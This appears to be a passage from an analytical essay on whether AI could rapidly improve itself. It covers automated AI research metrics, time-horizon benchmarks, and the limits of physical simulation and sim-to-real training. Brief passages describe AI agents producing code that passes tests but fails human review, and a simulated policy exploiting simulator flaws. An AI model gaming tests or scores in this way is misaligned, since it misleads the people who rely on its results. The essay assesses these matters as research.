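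Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a similar task. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

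Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives an idea of what happens when little room is left. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had six models try to speed up an already heavily optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise.

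METR estimated that each 1% had taken the volunteers about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, and two of the most active contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed. The maintainer thought he could in principle use about 70% of the AI-generated ideas, though many weren't very original. Mythos Preview might have done better than the models METR tested, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a self-improvement loop would soon be working on code that earlier rounds had already optimised, so it would resemble the speedrun more than Anthropic's test.

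### Research without a stopwatch

Speed is easy to measure, but much of AI research has no such score. Anthropic tried its agents on a more open problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lower reference point was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the upper one was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method recovered:

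(result − lower point)/(upper point − lower point)

If the two points were 60 and 80, a result of 70 would count as 50%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". As with other small trials, the agents may have found something that works only in small models, or that improves only that score.

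A study by a Princeton-based group gave AI agents less clearly defined goals. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that researchers with two unpublished papers wrote down their main questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of one budget unspent. Their own AI reviews had identified many of the faults the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

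Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. One commenter noted that the software around the model, which handled its budget and notes, could have caused some of the failures. If so, those failures may be fairly easy to fix.

Anthropic has tried to measure the judgement involved. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had made an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the human's choice. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, where the human's next move was already good, the models won only about 20% of the time. An AI working alone would need to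 tell these two kinds of moment apart before its suggestions could replace a researcher's judgement.

Anthropic thinks this matters less than it seems, because breakthrough ideas come years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That fairly describes much of the work, but someone still has to decide which results from small trials to believe, and the agents in the Princeton study did this badly.

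### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on what agents do in day-to-day AI research. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, still, and a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

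OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November, estimates how often agents finish a task alone:

| Type of task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Launching training runs | – | 35% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models to users | – | 25% |

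Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The low figure for code is surprising because models do so well on coding tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

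The agents are still valuable. OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. The median answer to a separate question about their team's headcount was 40%.

OpenAI also asked researchers where the ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every idea they considered central, and said the models helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they worked out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who handled later training and safety monitoring still named only human ideas. One interviewee had no confidence that people would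 keep their advantage for long.

### How much faster the whole cycle has become

We cannot infer how much faster the models improve from how much faster the steps become. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and about 15 interviews. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It judged that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate of that share as about 80%, though the estimate is very uncertain.

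Employees had reported far larger effects, with some estimating in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate of 12 were accurate, it would be compatible with METR's figure, because if half the work went 12 times faster and the other half did not speed up, the whole would go about 1.8 times faster.

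Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR added that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index could overstate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. It could also understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

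Doubling the rate of progress means doing two years' work in one. That is a large effect for a technology to have on its own development, but it is still very far from FOOM. METR saw no significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute, that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this.

### Time horizons

METR is better known for measuring how long a task an AI can handle. People first complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains how it fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The curve amounts to

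odds of success = (*h*/*t*)<sup>β</sup>

where *t* is the time a person needs and β describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a time horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under seven. The horizon is not the time the model itself spends, which may be much shorter.

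The best model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed an earlier set of METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and the available data can't be used to test this.

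METR's update also includes tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

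Real work seems to be harder for AI agents than METR's benchmark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolating from benchmarks would give figures 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The OpenAI estimate also depends on how Naam adjusted the data for unclear instructions and faulty tools, which another analyst might do differently.

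### Reed's objection to internal tests

Reed expects this gap to widen if AI takes over AI research, because an isolated laboratory can judge a new model only by its own tests. He imagines a future model, Claude 8, trying to improve its successor's ability to become president of the United States. It has only a test called something like "Become-POTUS", and nobody knows whether a model that scored high on it would win an election.

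Reed's evidence comes from SWE-bench, in which a model receives a real codebase and a bug report and has to write a fix. He writes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He describes the graders as AI, but the standard version of the benchmark runs the project's own tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) found a similar gap. Agents' code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Code that passes the tests might still be hard to read or break a project's conventions.

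These results show that the tests are too lenient, but Reed needs the stronger claim that improving the score stops improving the code. Suppose maintainers would accept half of the fixes that pass. If a later model raises the number of passing fixes from 40 out of 100 to 80, the number maintainers would accept rises from 20 to 40, so real quality doubles along with the score. The loop fails only if the accepted share falls as quickly as the score rises. Leo Gao and colleagues found that this happens when developers train a model too hard against a learned judge, but Reed doesn't show that it has happened with code.

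Anthropic's experience suggests that AI has also become better at writing usable code. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. They have to work with the code, so they are better judges than a fixed test, though they are hardly neutral. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, but a Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded, so this figure has the weakness Reed describes.

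Reed accepts that coding is an exception, because an AI company uses its own programming tools and learns quickly when they fail. The same is true of AI research, where a better research agent works on the next model and its users soon find out whether it helps. So his objection allows a fast loop that produces better and better AI researchers, but not one that produces systems able to run a company or design a weapon.

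### Does skill in one field carry over to others?

If practice at AI research made models better at everything, the missing tests wouldn't matter much. Anthropic expects something like this, writing that systems able to automate AI research would probably have skills that transfer to the rest of science.

Some skills clearly transfer. The model in *Absolute Zero* practised only on code but also got better at mathematics. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in widely used software within weeks, so its skill extended beyond artificial tests. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 466* that one of the company's general-purpose models completed a set of robot tasks 20 times faster than an earlier human record. However, a speed record is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a task that nobody knew how to specify. In the first two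 cases, the skills transferred only to work that a computer can largely check.

The evidence is weaker for work that a computer can't check. The models that handle day-long software tasks could not design a useful test for METR. Reed adds that AI companies don't act as if they expect skills to transfer much between fields. They buy practice environments from firms such as Mechanize, where an engineer may spend a week building one to correct a single failure in a leading model. If practice in one field reliably improved the rest, he argues, the companies would have shown it by now. But buying these environments would make sense even if skills transferred fairly well, as long as direct practice worked better.

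A laboratory could also look for better ways of learning first and use them to learn particular skills later. Such methods can be useful well beyond the problems they were first tested on. AlphaZero had to learn chess and shogi separately, but the same training method worked for both. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation in 2017, and others soon used it for images and proteins.

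Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could repeat this for a general learning method, because it would lack varied enough problems for comparing candidates. He also cites work by Anson Ho and Beren Millidge suggesting that much of the recent improvement for a given amount of computation came from better data rather than better algorithms. But a data centre has more variety than he allows. The laboratory could train a learner on some games, programming languages and scientific datasets, then measure how quickly the learner picks up others it has never seen. The main gap would be in problems where feedback is late, ambiguous or affected by people's reactions, and a method that won every internal comparison might still do badly on those.

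An AI that learned quickly enough wouldn't need to be good at everything when it left the data centre. Some recent results suggest that this kind of learning may be possible. Clark describes MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which a model can give a program inputs and see its outputs, then has to write its own version from scratch. Models have done this for programs that would take a person weeks to write. They learn how an unfamiliar system behaves by experimenting on it, as a newly released AI would have to do.

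However, a model can query a program any number of times and get each result almost at once. Reed contrasts this with designing a drone for the war in Ukraine. He thinks AI could already help design one, but doubts that even a much better model could do the whole job without advice from people at the front or the chance to see its first prototypes crash.

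## Limits on simulating physical systems

An AI could avoid some of those crashes if it could calculate beforehand how each drone would fly. Physicists already know most of the laws it would need. Erwin Schrödinger's 1926 equation describes how electrons behave in nearly all ordinary matter, and their behaviour determines how strong an alloy is, what colour an LED glows and how a drug binds to a protein.

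Simulations still give wrong answers, for four reasons. An exact calculation may need too much computing. The approximation that replaces it may be wrong by an unknown amount. Small errors may grow as the simulation runs, and the system's starting state may be unknown. More computing power helps a lot with some of these problems but hardly at all with others.

### The cost of an exact answer

The solution of Schrödinger's equation is a wave function, which gives a number for every possible arrangement of a system's electrons. Suppose a computer divides space into K points along each of its three dimensions. One electron then has K³ possible positions. A second electron has K³ positions for each position of the first, which makes K⁶ arrangements, and for N electrons the number is

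K<sup>3N</sup>

A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. On a coarse grid of 10 points per dimension, their wave function has 10<sup>84</sup> values, more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Each additional electron multiplies the number of values by 1,000. Because electrons are interchangeable, a computer could store about 10<sup>54</sup> of the values and work out the rest, but the Earth has only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms.

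A chemist usually wants one number, such as the energy, rather than the whole table, and density functional theory can in principle supply it from much less data. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that a system's lowest energy depends only on its electron density, the average number of electrons near each point. On the same grid, the density is just 1,000 numbers. But physicists have to approximate one part of the energy, the exchange–correlation functional, because nobody has a usable exact formula for it. This part covers the ways electrons avoid each other. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that an efficient way to compute the functional exactly for every system would solve a class of problems that most computer scientists think are too hard even for quantum computers.

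titotal, the computational physicist who disputed the falling-apple claim, compared two approximations in another post from 2023. The simpler one, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform cloud. The other, GW, calculates how the surrounding electrons rearrange themselves and weaken each electron's influence. LDA's running time grows as N³ and GW's as N⁴. titotal supposed that for 100 electrons a small supercomputer would need one minute for LDA and 100 minutes for GW:

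| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

These figures are approximate and real programs vary, but a computer 10,000 times faster would still let GW handle only ten times as many electrons. A perfect crystal takes less computation than its size suggests because its structure repeats. A grain of salt has about 10<sup>19</sup> electrons, but a calculation for one small repeating unit describes the whole grain.

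titotal's test question was how long it would take to calculate any material's band gap to within 1%. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current, and it determines which light a solar cell absorbs. His answer was that no practical method could guarantee 1%, however long it ran.

A larger test has since given a similar result. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of GW with measured gaps. LDA gives gaps about 50% too small. Across the 94 materials for which every method tested produced an answer, the best version of GW was wrong by 0.30 electronvolts on average, and the better of two leading density functionals by 0.58. Silicon's gap is about 1.1 electronvolts, so an error of 0.30 would be more than a quarter of it.

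Computing time also limited the test. Großmann and colleagues had hoped to cover 472 materials, but they tried the most demanding versions only on crystals with six atoms or fewer in the repeating unit. Even then, the most accurate version finished on only 101 of 171 materials. The project took several million hours of processor time.

### Errors that cancel

A method's average error doesn't show how wrong its answer is for a particular material. LDA overestimates how much the surrounding electrons weaken each other's influence, and the simplest version of GW underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. When Großmann and colleagues started from a newer functional that predicts band gaps more accurately by itself, the final results were less accurate.

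The best method also benefits from luck. It gives diamond a band gap of 5.64 electronvolts, close to the measured 5.5. But the calculation leaves out the vibrations of the atoms, which lower diamond's gap by about 0.4, and an unrelated error in the other direction hides the omission. For copper chloride the errors do not cancel, and the method gives 2.84, while experiments give 3.4. A less advanced version gets closer, at 3.64. An AI could learn which materials the method is likely to get wrong, but it would need measured values to do so, and there may not be any for a new class of materials.

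A good calculation can also be more reliable than a published measurement. One experiment put the band gap of beryllium selenide at 5.5 electronvolts, far above the calculated 3.98. A later experiment found 3.8 ± 0.2, and the earlier one had probably measured a different transition. This supports Anissimov's view that a tested model can replace some experiments.

### Learning from better calculations

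In 2023 titotal wrote that machine learning had mostly made density functional theory calculations faster, not more accurate, though he said it might lead to a better exchange–correlation functional. Microsoft has since built one, called Skala, which uses a neural network in place of the formula that physicists write by hand.

In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the current version of Skala, an exchange-correlation functional, on about 400,000 energy differences. These came from slower, more accurate calculations on small molecules, not from new measurements. On a standard collection of 55 chemistry tests, Skala has a weighted average error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole, against 3.2 for the best established functional in their comparison. Functionals of that type take roughly three to six times as long to evaluate as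 Skala.

Chemists aim for errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole, because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier E that the molecules have to cross:

speed ∝ e<sup>−E/RT</sup>

At room temperature RT is about 0.593 kilocalories per mole, so an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of e<sup>1/0.593</sup>, or about 5. Skala's average error on one standard set of barriers is 1.75 kilocalories per mole, which corresponds to a factor of about 19. Its predictions are often accurate enough to identify the faster of two reactions, but not to estimate reliably how long either will take.

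Skala is a good example of progress by internal simulation. It was trained on the results of a computationally demanding method that works for small molecules, and it can handle larger ones with much less computing power. This required no new laboratory experiments. Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* reports that the current version was trained on 2.5 times as much data as its predecessor and is substantially more accurate. However, chemists trust the demanding method because decades of experiments agree with it, so Skala's training data still depend on past measurements.

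The training data also limit Skala. When Luise and colleagues trained it only on molecules at rest and on reaction paths, it predicted molecular shapes no better than much simpler functionals, but it improved after they added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules. Systems with strongly correlated electrons, such as many compounds of transition metals, remain difficult because accurate training data are hard to compute. According to The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft’s Skala AI Model Joins CP2K to Improve Quantum Mechanical Simulations*, an extension to repeating solids such as semiconductors is still to come, so titotal's question about band gaps remains unanswered for Skala.

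### Two protons and a neural network

A second kind of model, called a neural interatomic potential, leaves out the electrons and predicts the energy directly from the positions of the atoms. It can be thousands of times faster than density functional theory, but it usually learns from density functional calculations and so inherits their errors. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 140 million of these calculations, which cover 83 elements and took billions of processor hours. Meta's *UMA* (2025) describes a family of models trained partly on an early release of this dataset.

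In *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?*, Lee and Dieng (2025) tested five leading models on a problem a physics student could solve, calculating the energy of two protons with no electrons. Protons repel each other, so by Coulomb's law the energy is positive at every distance. At one ångström, about the length of a chemical bond, it is 332 kilocalories per mole. All five models predicted that the protons would form an extremely stable pair, with an energy of about −500 kilocalories per mole even when they were far apart.

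Two bare protons are an unusual test for a chemistry model, and most of the five models did well on the ordinary hydrogen molecule. But they also made serious mistakes on simple molecules such as nitrogen and fluorine when Lee and Dieng stretched or squeezed the bond. Four of the models were trained on a dataset that includes more than 61,000 examples of two-atom systems.

In another experiment, Lee and Dieng trained smaller models on growing numbers of stable molecules. The models' error on other molecules from the same collection fell steadily. But their predictions barely changed as a hydrogen molecule stretched, as if it had no bond to break, and more training data did not help. An AI that tested its simulator only on molecules like those in the training data would have seen it improve, with no warning that it failed on unfamiliar ones. Inventing a new material or machine often means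 working with unfamiliar systems.

### A wave function that can be scored without an experiment

A neural network can also represent the wave function itself, without storing it as a table. This method has an unusual advantage, which is that physics supplies a score. For any trial wave function Ψ,

average energy of Ψ ≥ true lowest energy

A training program can therefore adjust the network to lower the energy, which can never fall below the correct value except through random error in estimating the average. The estimate also varies from one arrangement of the electrons to another, and this variation disappears when the wave function is exact, so it gives some indication of how much error remains. This is much closer to AlphaZero learning from the rules of chess than to a model learning from somebody else's calculations.

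Foster, Schätzle and colleagues trained a network called Orbformer in this way on 22,350 arrangements of small molecules (*An ab initio foundation model of wavefunctions*, 2025). People chose the molecules, but the training used no energies from experiments or other programs. After further training on the molecules of interest, Orbformer reached an accuracy of 1 kilocalorie per mole on several bond-breaking problems, where standard methods often fail. The largest system had 106 electrons, far too many for an exact table.

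One test was a reaction between ethene and butadiene. Chemists had long debated whether its two bonds form at the same time or one after the other. Orbformer's energy barrier for the simultaneous route agreed almost perfectly with the measured barrier, while its barrier for the stepwise route was about 9.9 kilocalories per mole too high to match. A chemist would have picked the right mechanism from the calculation alone.

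Neural networks weaken the argument that simulating physical systems takes too much computation. The K<sup>3N</sup> values of a wave function are not independent, and a network can learn enough of the pattern to avoid listing them. *The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry* (2026) reports that errors in such networks fall along a power law as the networks grow. It also describes work on solids that cut the training computation fiftyfold by starting with a network trained on a smaller piece of the crystal. Nobody has shown that the pattern stays learnable for every material, and a molecule in a vacuum is still much simpler than the same molecule in a cell.

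### AlphaFold and fifty years of measurements

An obvious objection to titotal is that protein folding once looked just as hopeless. A direct simulation moves every atom in steps of about two femtoseconds, so following a protein for one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. Kelly made fun of a scenario in which an AI solved the problem in a few hours. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) later described a program that predicts a protein's final shape from its amino acid sequence, usually within minutes or hours, without simulating the folding.

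AlphaFold could skip the simulation because researchers had already measured so many protein structures. They have deposited them in the Protein Data Bank since 1971, often after months of work on a single one. According to *Structural biology*, AlphaFold 2 was trained on more than 170,000 of these structures, and its public database now has about 200 million predictions. AlphaFold 2 also compares each protein with related ones from other species, and the differences give clues about which parts of the protein touch.

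Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, note that after decades of effort, measured structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold gave confident predictions for 58%. Kelly was therefore wrong to treat a quick solution as absurd, but the case fits his view that somebody has to collect the data, because experimenters had spent five decades doing so before DeepMind trained AlphaFold.

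The scenario he attacked also needs more than folded shapes, because a nanodevice has to move, bind to other molecules and respond to signals. AlphaFold tends to predict one stable shape, although many proteins work by switching between several. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* gives the example of adenylate kinase, an enzyme that opens and closes as it works. AlphaFold predicts the closed form accurately but misses the open one.

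AlphaFold 3 is also surprisingly insensitive to damaging mutations. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* describes a test in which researchers replaced amino acids with ones chosen to disrupt the protein. On average, they could change up to 40% of the sequence before AlphaFold 3 predicted a clearly different fold. Natural proteins that differ this much often have the same fold, but evolution has removed the unstable versions, and the sequences in this test had not gone through that selection.

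Predictions of how drugs bind have a similar problem. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 places a small molecule within two ångströms of its measured position in 80.5% of cases on a standard test, although some of those cases may resemble the training data. *Beyond rigid docking* describes how Masters and colleagues changed the amino acids that hold the molecule in place. AlphaFold 3 often predicted the same position even when the changes removed the attraction between protein and molecule or blocked the binding pocket. A drug designer would need another way to find out whether the molecule binds at all.

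A future model might learn these things too, but it would need data about motion, binding and failed proteins, and researchers have collected far less of this data than data about stable structures. The model could also compute some of it with methods like Orbformer, if they become efficient enough for molecules with thousands of atoms.

### Weather and the growth of errors

Weather forecasters have good equations, fast computers and decades of records, but they can't say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two nearly identical states soon become very different. An error that starts at size δ and grows at rate λ has size δe<sup>λt</sup> after time t. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size Δ, it lasts for

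t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately divides δ by 1,000 and extends the forecast by

(1/0.35) × ln 1000 ≈ 20 days

A second thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. Intelligence can do little to change this, because λ is a property of the atmosphere and δ depends on the instruments.

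The formula may even be too generous. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small whirls of air change faster than large ones, so smaller errors also grow faster. In a simple model of turbulence, an error spreads from whirls of one size to whirls twice as large, and each such step takes 0.63 times as long as the next one up. If the last and longest step takes five days, the total is at most

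5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

however small the first error was. Simulations by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues in 2019 suggested that forecasts of day-to-day weather, then useful for about ten days, could gain up to five more if the starting error fell tenfold.

AI has greatly reduced the computation needed to produce a weather forecast. Google DeepMind's GenCast, described in 2024, learned from 40 years of reconstructed weather and produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. It was more accurate than the leading European system on 97% of 1,320 measures. GenCast improved forecasts within the usual time range, but it did not show that anyone could forecast much further ahead.

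Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested the two-week limit in 2025 with GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model. They adjusted the starting conditions until the model's forecast matched the weather that had actually occurred as closely as possible. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. They concluded that the limit may not be real.

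Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, since choosing the starting conditions required knowing the outcome. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors that physical models show. A model without this effect would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is, so tests run entirely inside such models can't settle the question, though better measurements of the real atmosphere could.

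### A block of silicon

Weather forecasters can estimate the starting state from satellite and weather station data, but for many objects nobody has recorded the starting state at all. titotal gives the example of predicting the band gap of a block of silicon. The gap is about 1.1 electronvolts in a perfect crystal at room temperature, but about 1.7 in silicon with a disordered structure. It also depends on temperature, pressure and impurities. Without this information, the question has no single answer, even for a machine that could solve Schrödinger's equation exactly.

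Tiny differences in the starting state can have large effects. One phosphorus atom for every million silicon atoms makes silicon conduct electricity about a million times better. Großmann and colleagues calculated that an ideal crystal of copper sulphide has no band gap, but real samples have one of 1.1 to 1.2 electronvolts. In real samples, some atoms are missing and the others sit slightly away from their ideal positions, which is probably enough to open the gap.

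An AI can't deduce the impurities in a particular block of silicon from records that don't contain them, just as it can't deduce a random password. But it could measure them in minutes by shining light of different colours through a thin slice and seeing which colours the silicon absorbs. A GW calculation with 1,000 electrons takes two years by titotal's figures. Getting data from the real world is therefore not always slower than computation, and Kelly's objection is strongest where the measurement itself takes months or years.

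### Getting by without a full simulation

An AI can often do without the detailed predictions that the argument has so far assumed it needs, since people do without them all the time. An engineer designing a boiler uses the pressure and temperature of the steam and ignores where each molecule goes.

Computational irreducibility is Wolfram's idea that the only general way to learn what a system will do may be to run it step by step. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he argues that every irreducible system must still contain infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that can be predicted with a shortcut. The laws of steam are one such shortcut. He describes scientific progress as the discovery of more of these pockets, and suggests that a larger brain could keep more of them in mind at once.

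The existence of infinitely many computational shortcuts helps the case for FOOM, since an AI might find some that people have missed. AlphaFold found one for predicting the shapes of proteins. But an infinite number of shortcuts doesn't guarantee one for the question somebody cares about, just as the infinite set of even numbers doesn't include seven. Wolfram also thinks that no brain, however large, can overcome computational irreducibility.

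An AI could also choose plans that still work when its predictions are somewhat wrong. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of working the first time. The chance that all ten work is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If the AI prepares three independent ways to do each step, a step fails only when all three fail, which has a 0.1³ chance of happening. The chance that the whole plan works is then 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 99%. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but three designs based on the same faulty simulator may all fail together.

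Rough predictions are enough for some purposes, such as narrowing thousands of candidate materials to a few that a laboratory can test. A machine can also correct errors while it runs. If errors double every two days but a sensor lets the machine correct them every day, they grow by only 41% between corrections. A drone in gusty wind corrects its errors many times a second. It needs real-world input for as long as it flies, but getting that input doesn't delay it.

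The best reply to titotal may be that an AI can choose to build things whose behavior it can predict, as engineers already do. A digital circuit treats any voltage near the top of its range as a 1 and any voltage near the bottom as a 0, then passes on a clean signal. This removes small errors at every step, whereas in the atmosphere they grow. Designers can therefore predict what a chip with billions of transistors will compute without simulating its electrons.

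Even chips rarely work the first time. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects needed no second version before production. Logic errors were the most common reason for a second version, and an AI could in principle find those by computation alone. If so, chip design may need much less trial and error than it does today.

Making a system predictable usually means giving up some performance. A bridge can be several times stronger than its builders think necessary, so they can be quite uncertain about the wind and the steel. Rocket designers typically allow only about 1.4 times the expected load, because any extra metal would reduce the payload. They have to know much more exactly how the rocket will behave, so they test engines and tanks on the ground.

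An AI can't choose predictable parts when it has to work with something that already exists. Human cells did not evolve to be easy to predict, and a treatment for ageing has to work in the cells people have. The AI could still prefer treatments with simpler effects, such as replacing a hormone the body has stopped making, to ones that change hundreds of interacting genes. Insulin for diabetes is an example, but nobody knows whether such a simple treatment exists for ageing.

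## Training in simulated worlds: robots, cars and people

A simulator can be wrong about many details and still be useful for practice. Pilots rehearse engine failures in flight simulators that only roughly imitate a real aircraft, and much of what they learn works in the air. An AI can practise in thousands of simulators at once, so a laboratory with one robot can give its software centuries of practice in a few months. If every skill learned this way worked in the real world, an AI could learn to drive or perform surgery almost entirely in simulation.

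The usual method trains a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. The policy attempts a task, the simulator calculates what happens, and a scoring rule rates the result. Training then makes the more successful movements more likely. Eventually engineers copy the policy onto a real robot, where it almost always does worse. Researchers call this drop the sim-to-real gap. If J(π) is the average score of policy π, then

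gap = J<sub>simulator</sub>(π) − J<sub>world</sub>(π)

Training can widen the gap because it rewards whatever scores well in the simulator, including tricks that exploit its mistakes. If a simulator lets solid objects overlap slightly, a simulated hand may learn to grip a block by pushing a finger into it.

### Domain randomisation and the Rubik's Cube hand

One remedy is to train in many slightly wrong simulators instead of one. Domain randomisation changes the lighting, friction, weights and other settings from one practice run to the next. If ξ stands for the settings, training looks for the policy with the best average score across all of them:

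maximise E<sub>ξ</sub>[J(π, ξ)]

A policy can't depend on an exact amount of friction if the friction keeps changing. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, hoped that with enough variety in the simulation, the real world would look to the network like "just another variation". Their network, trained on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

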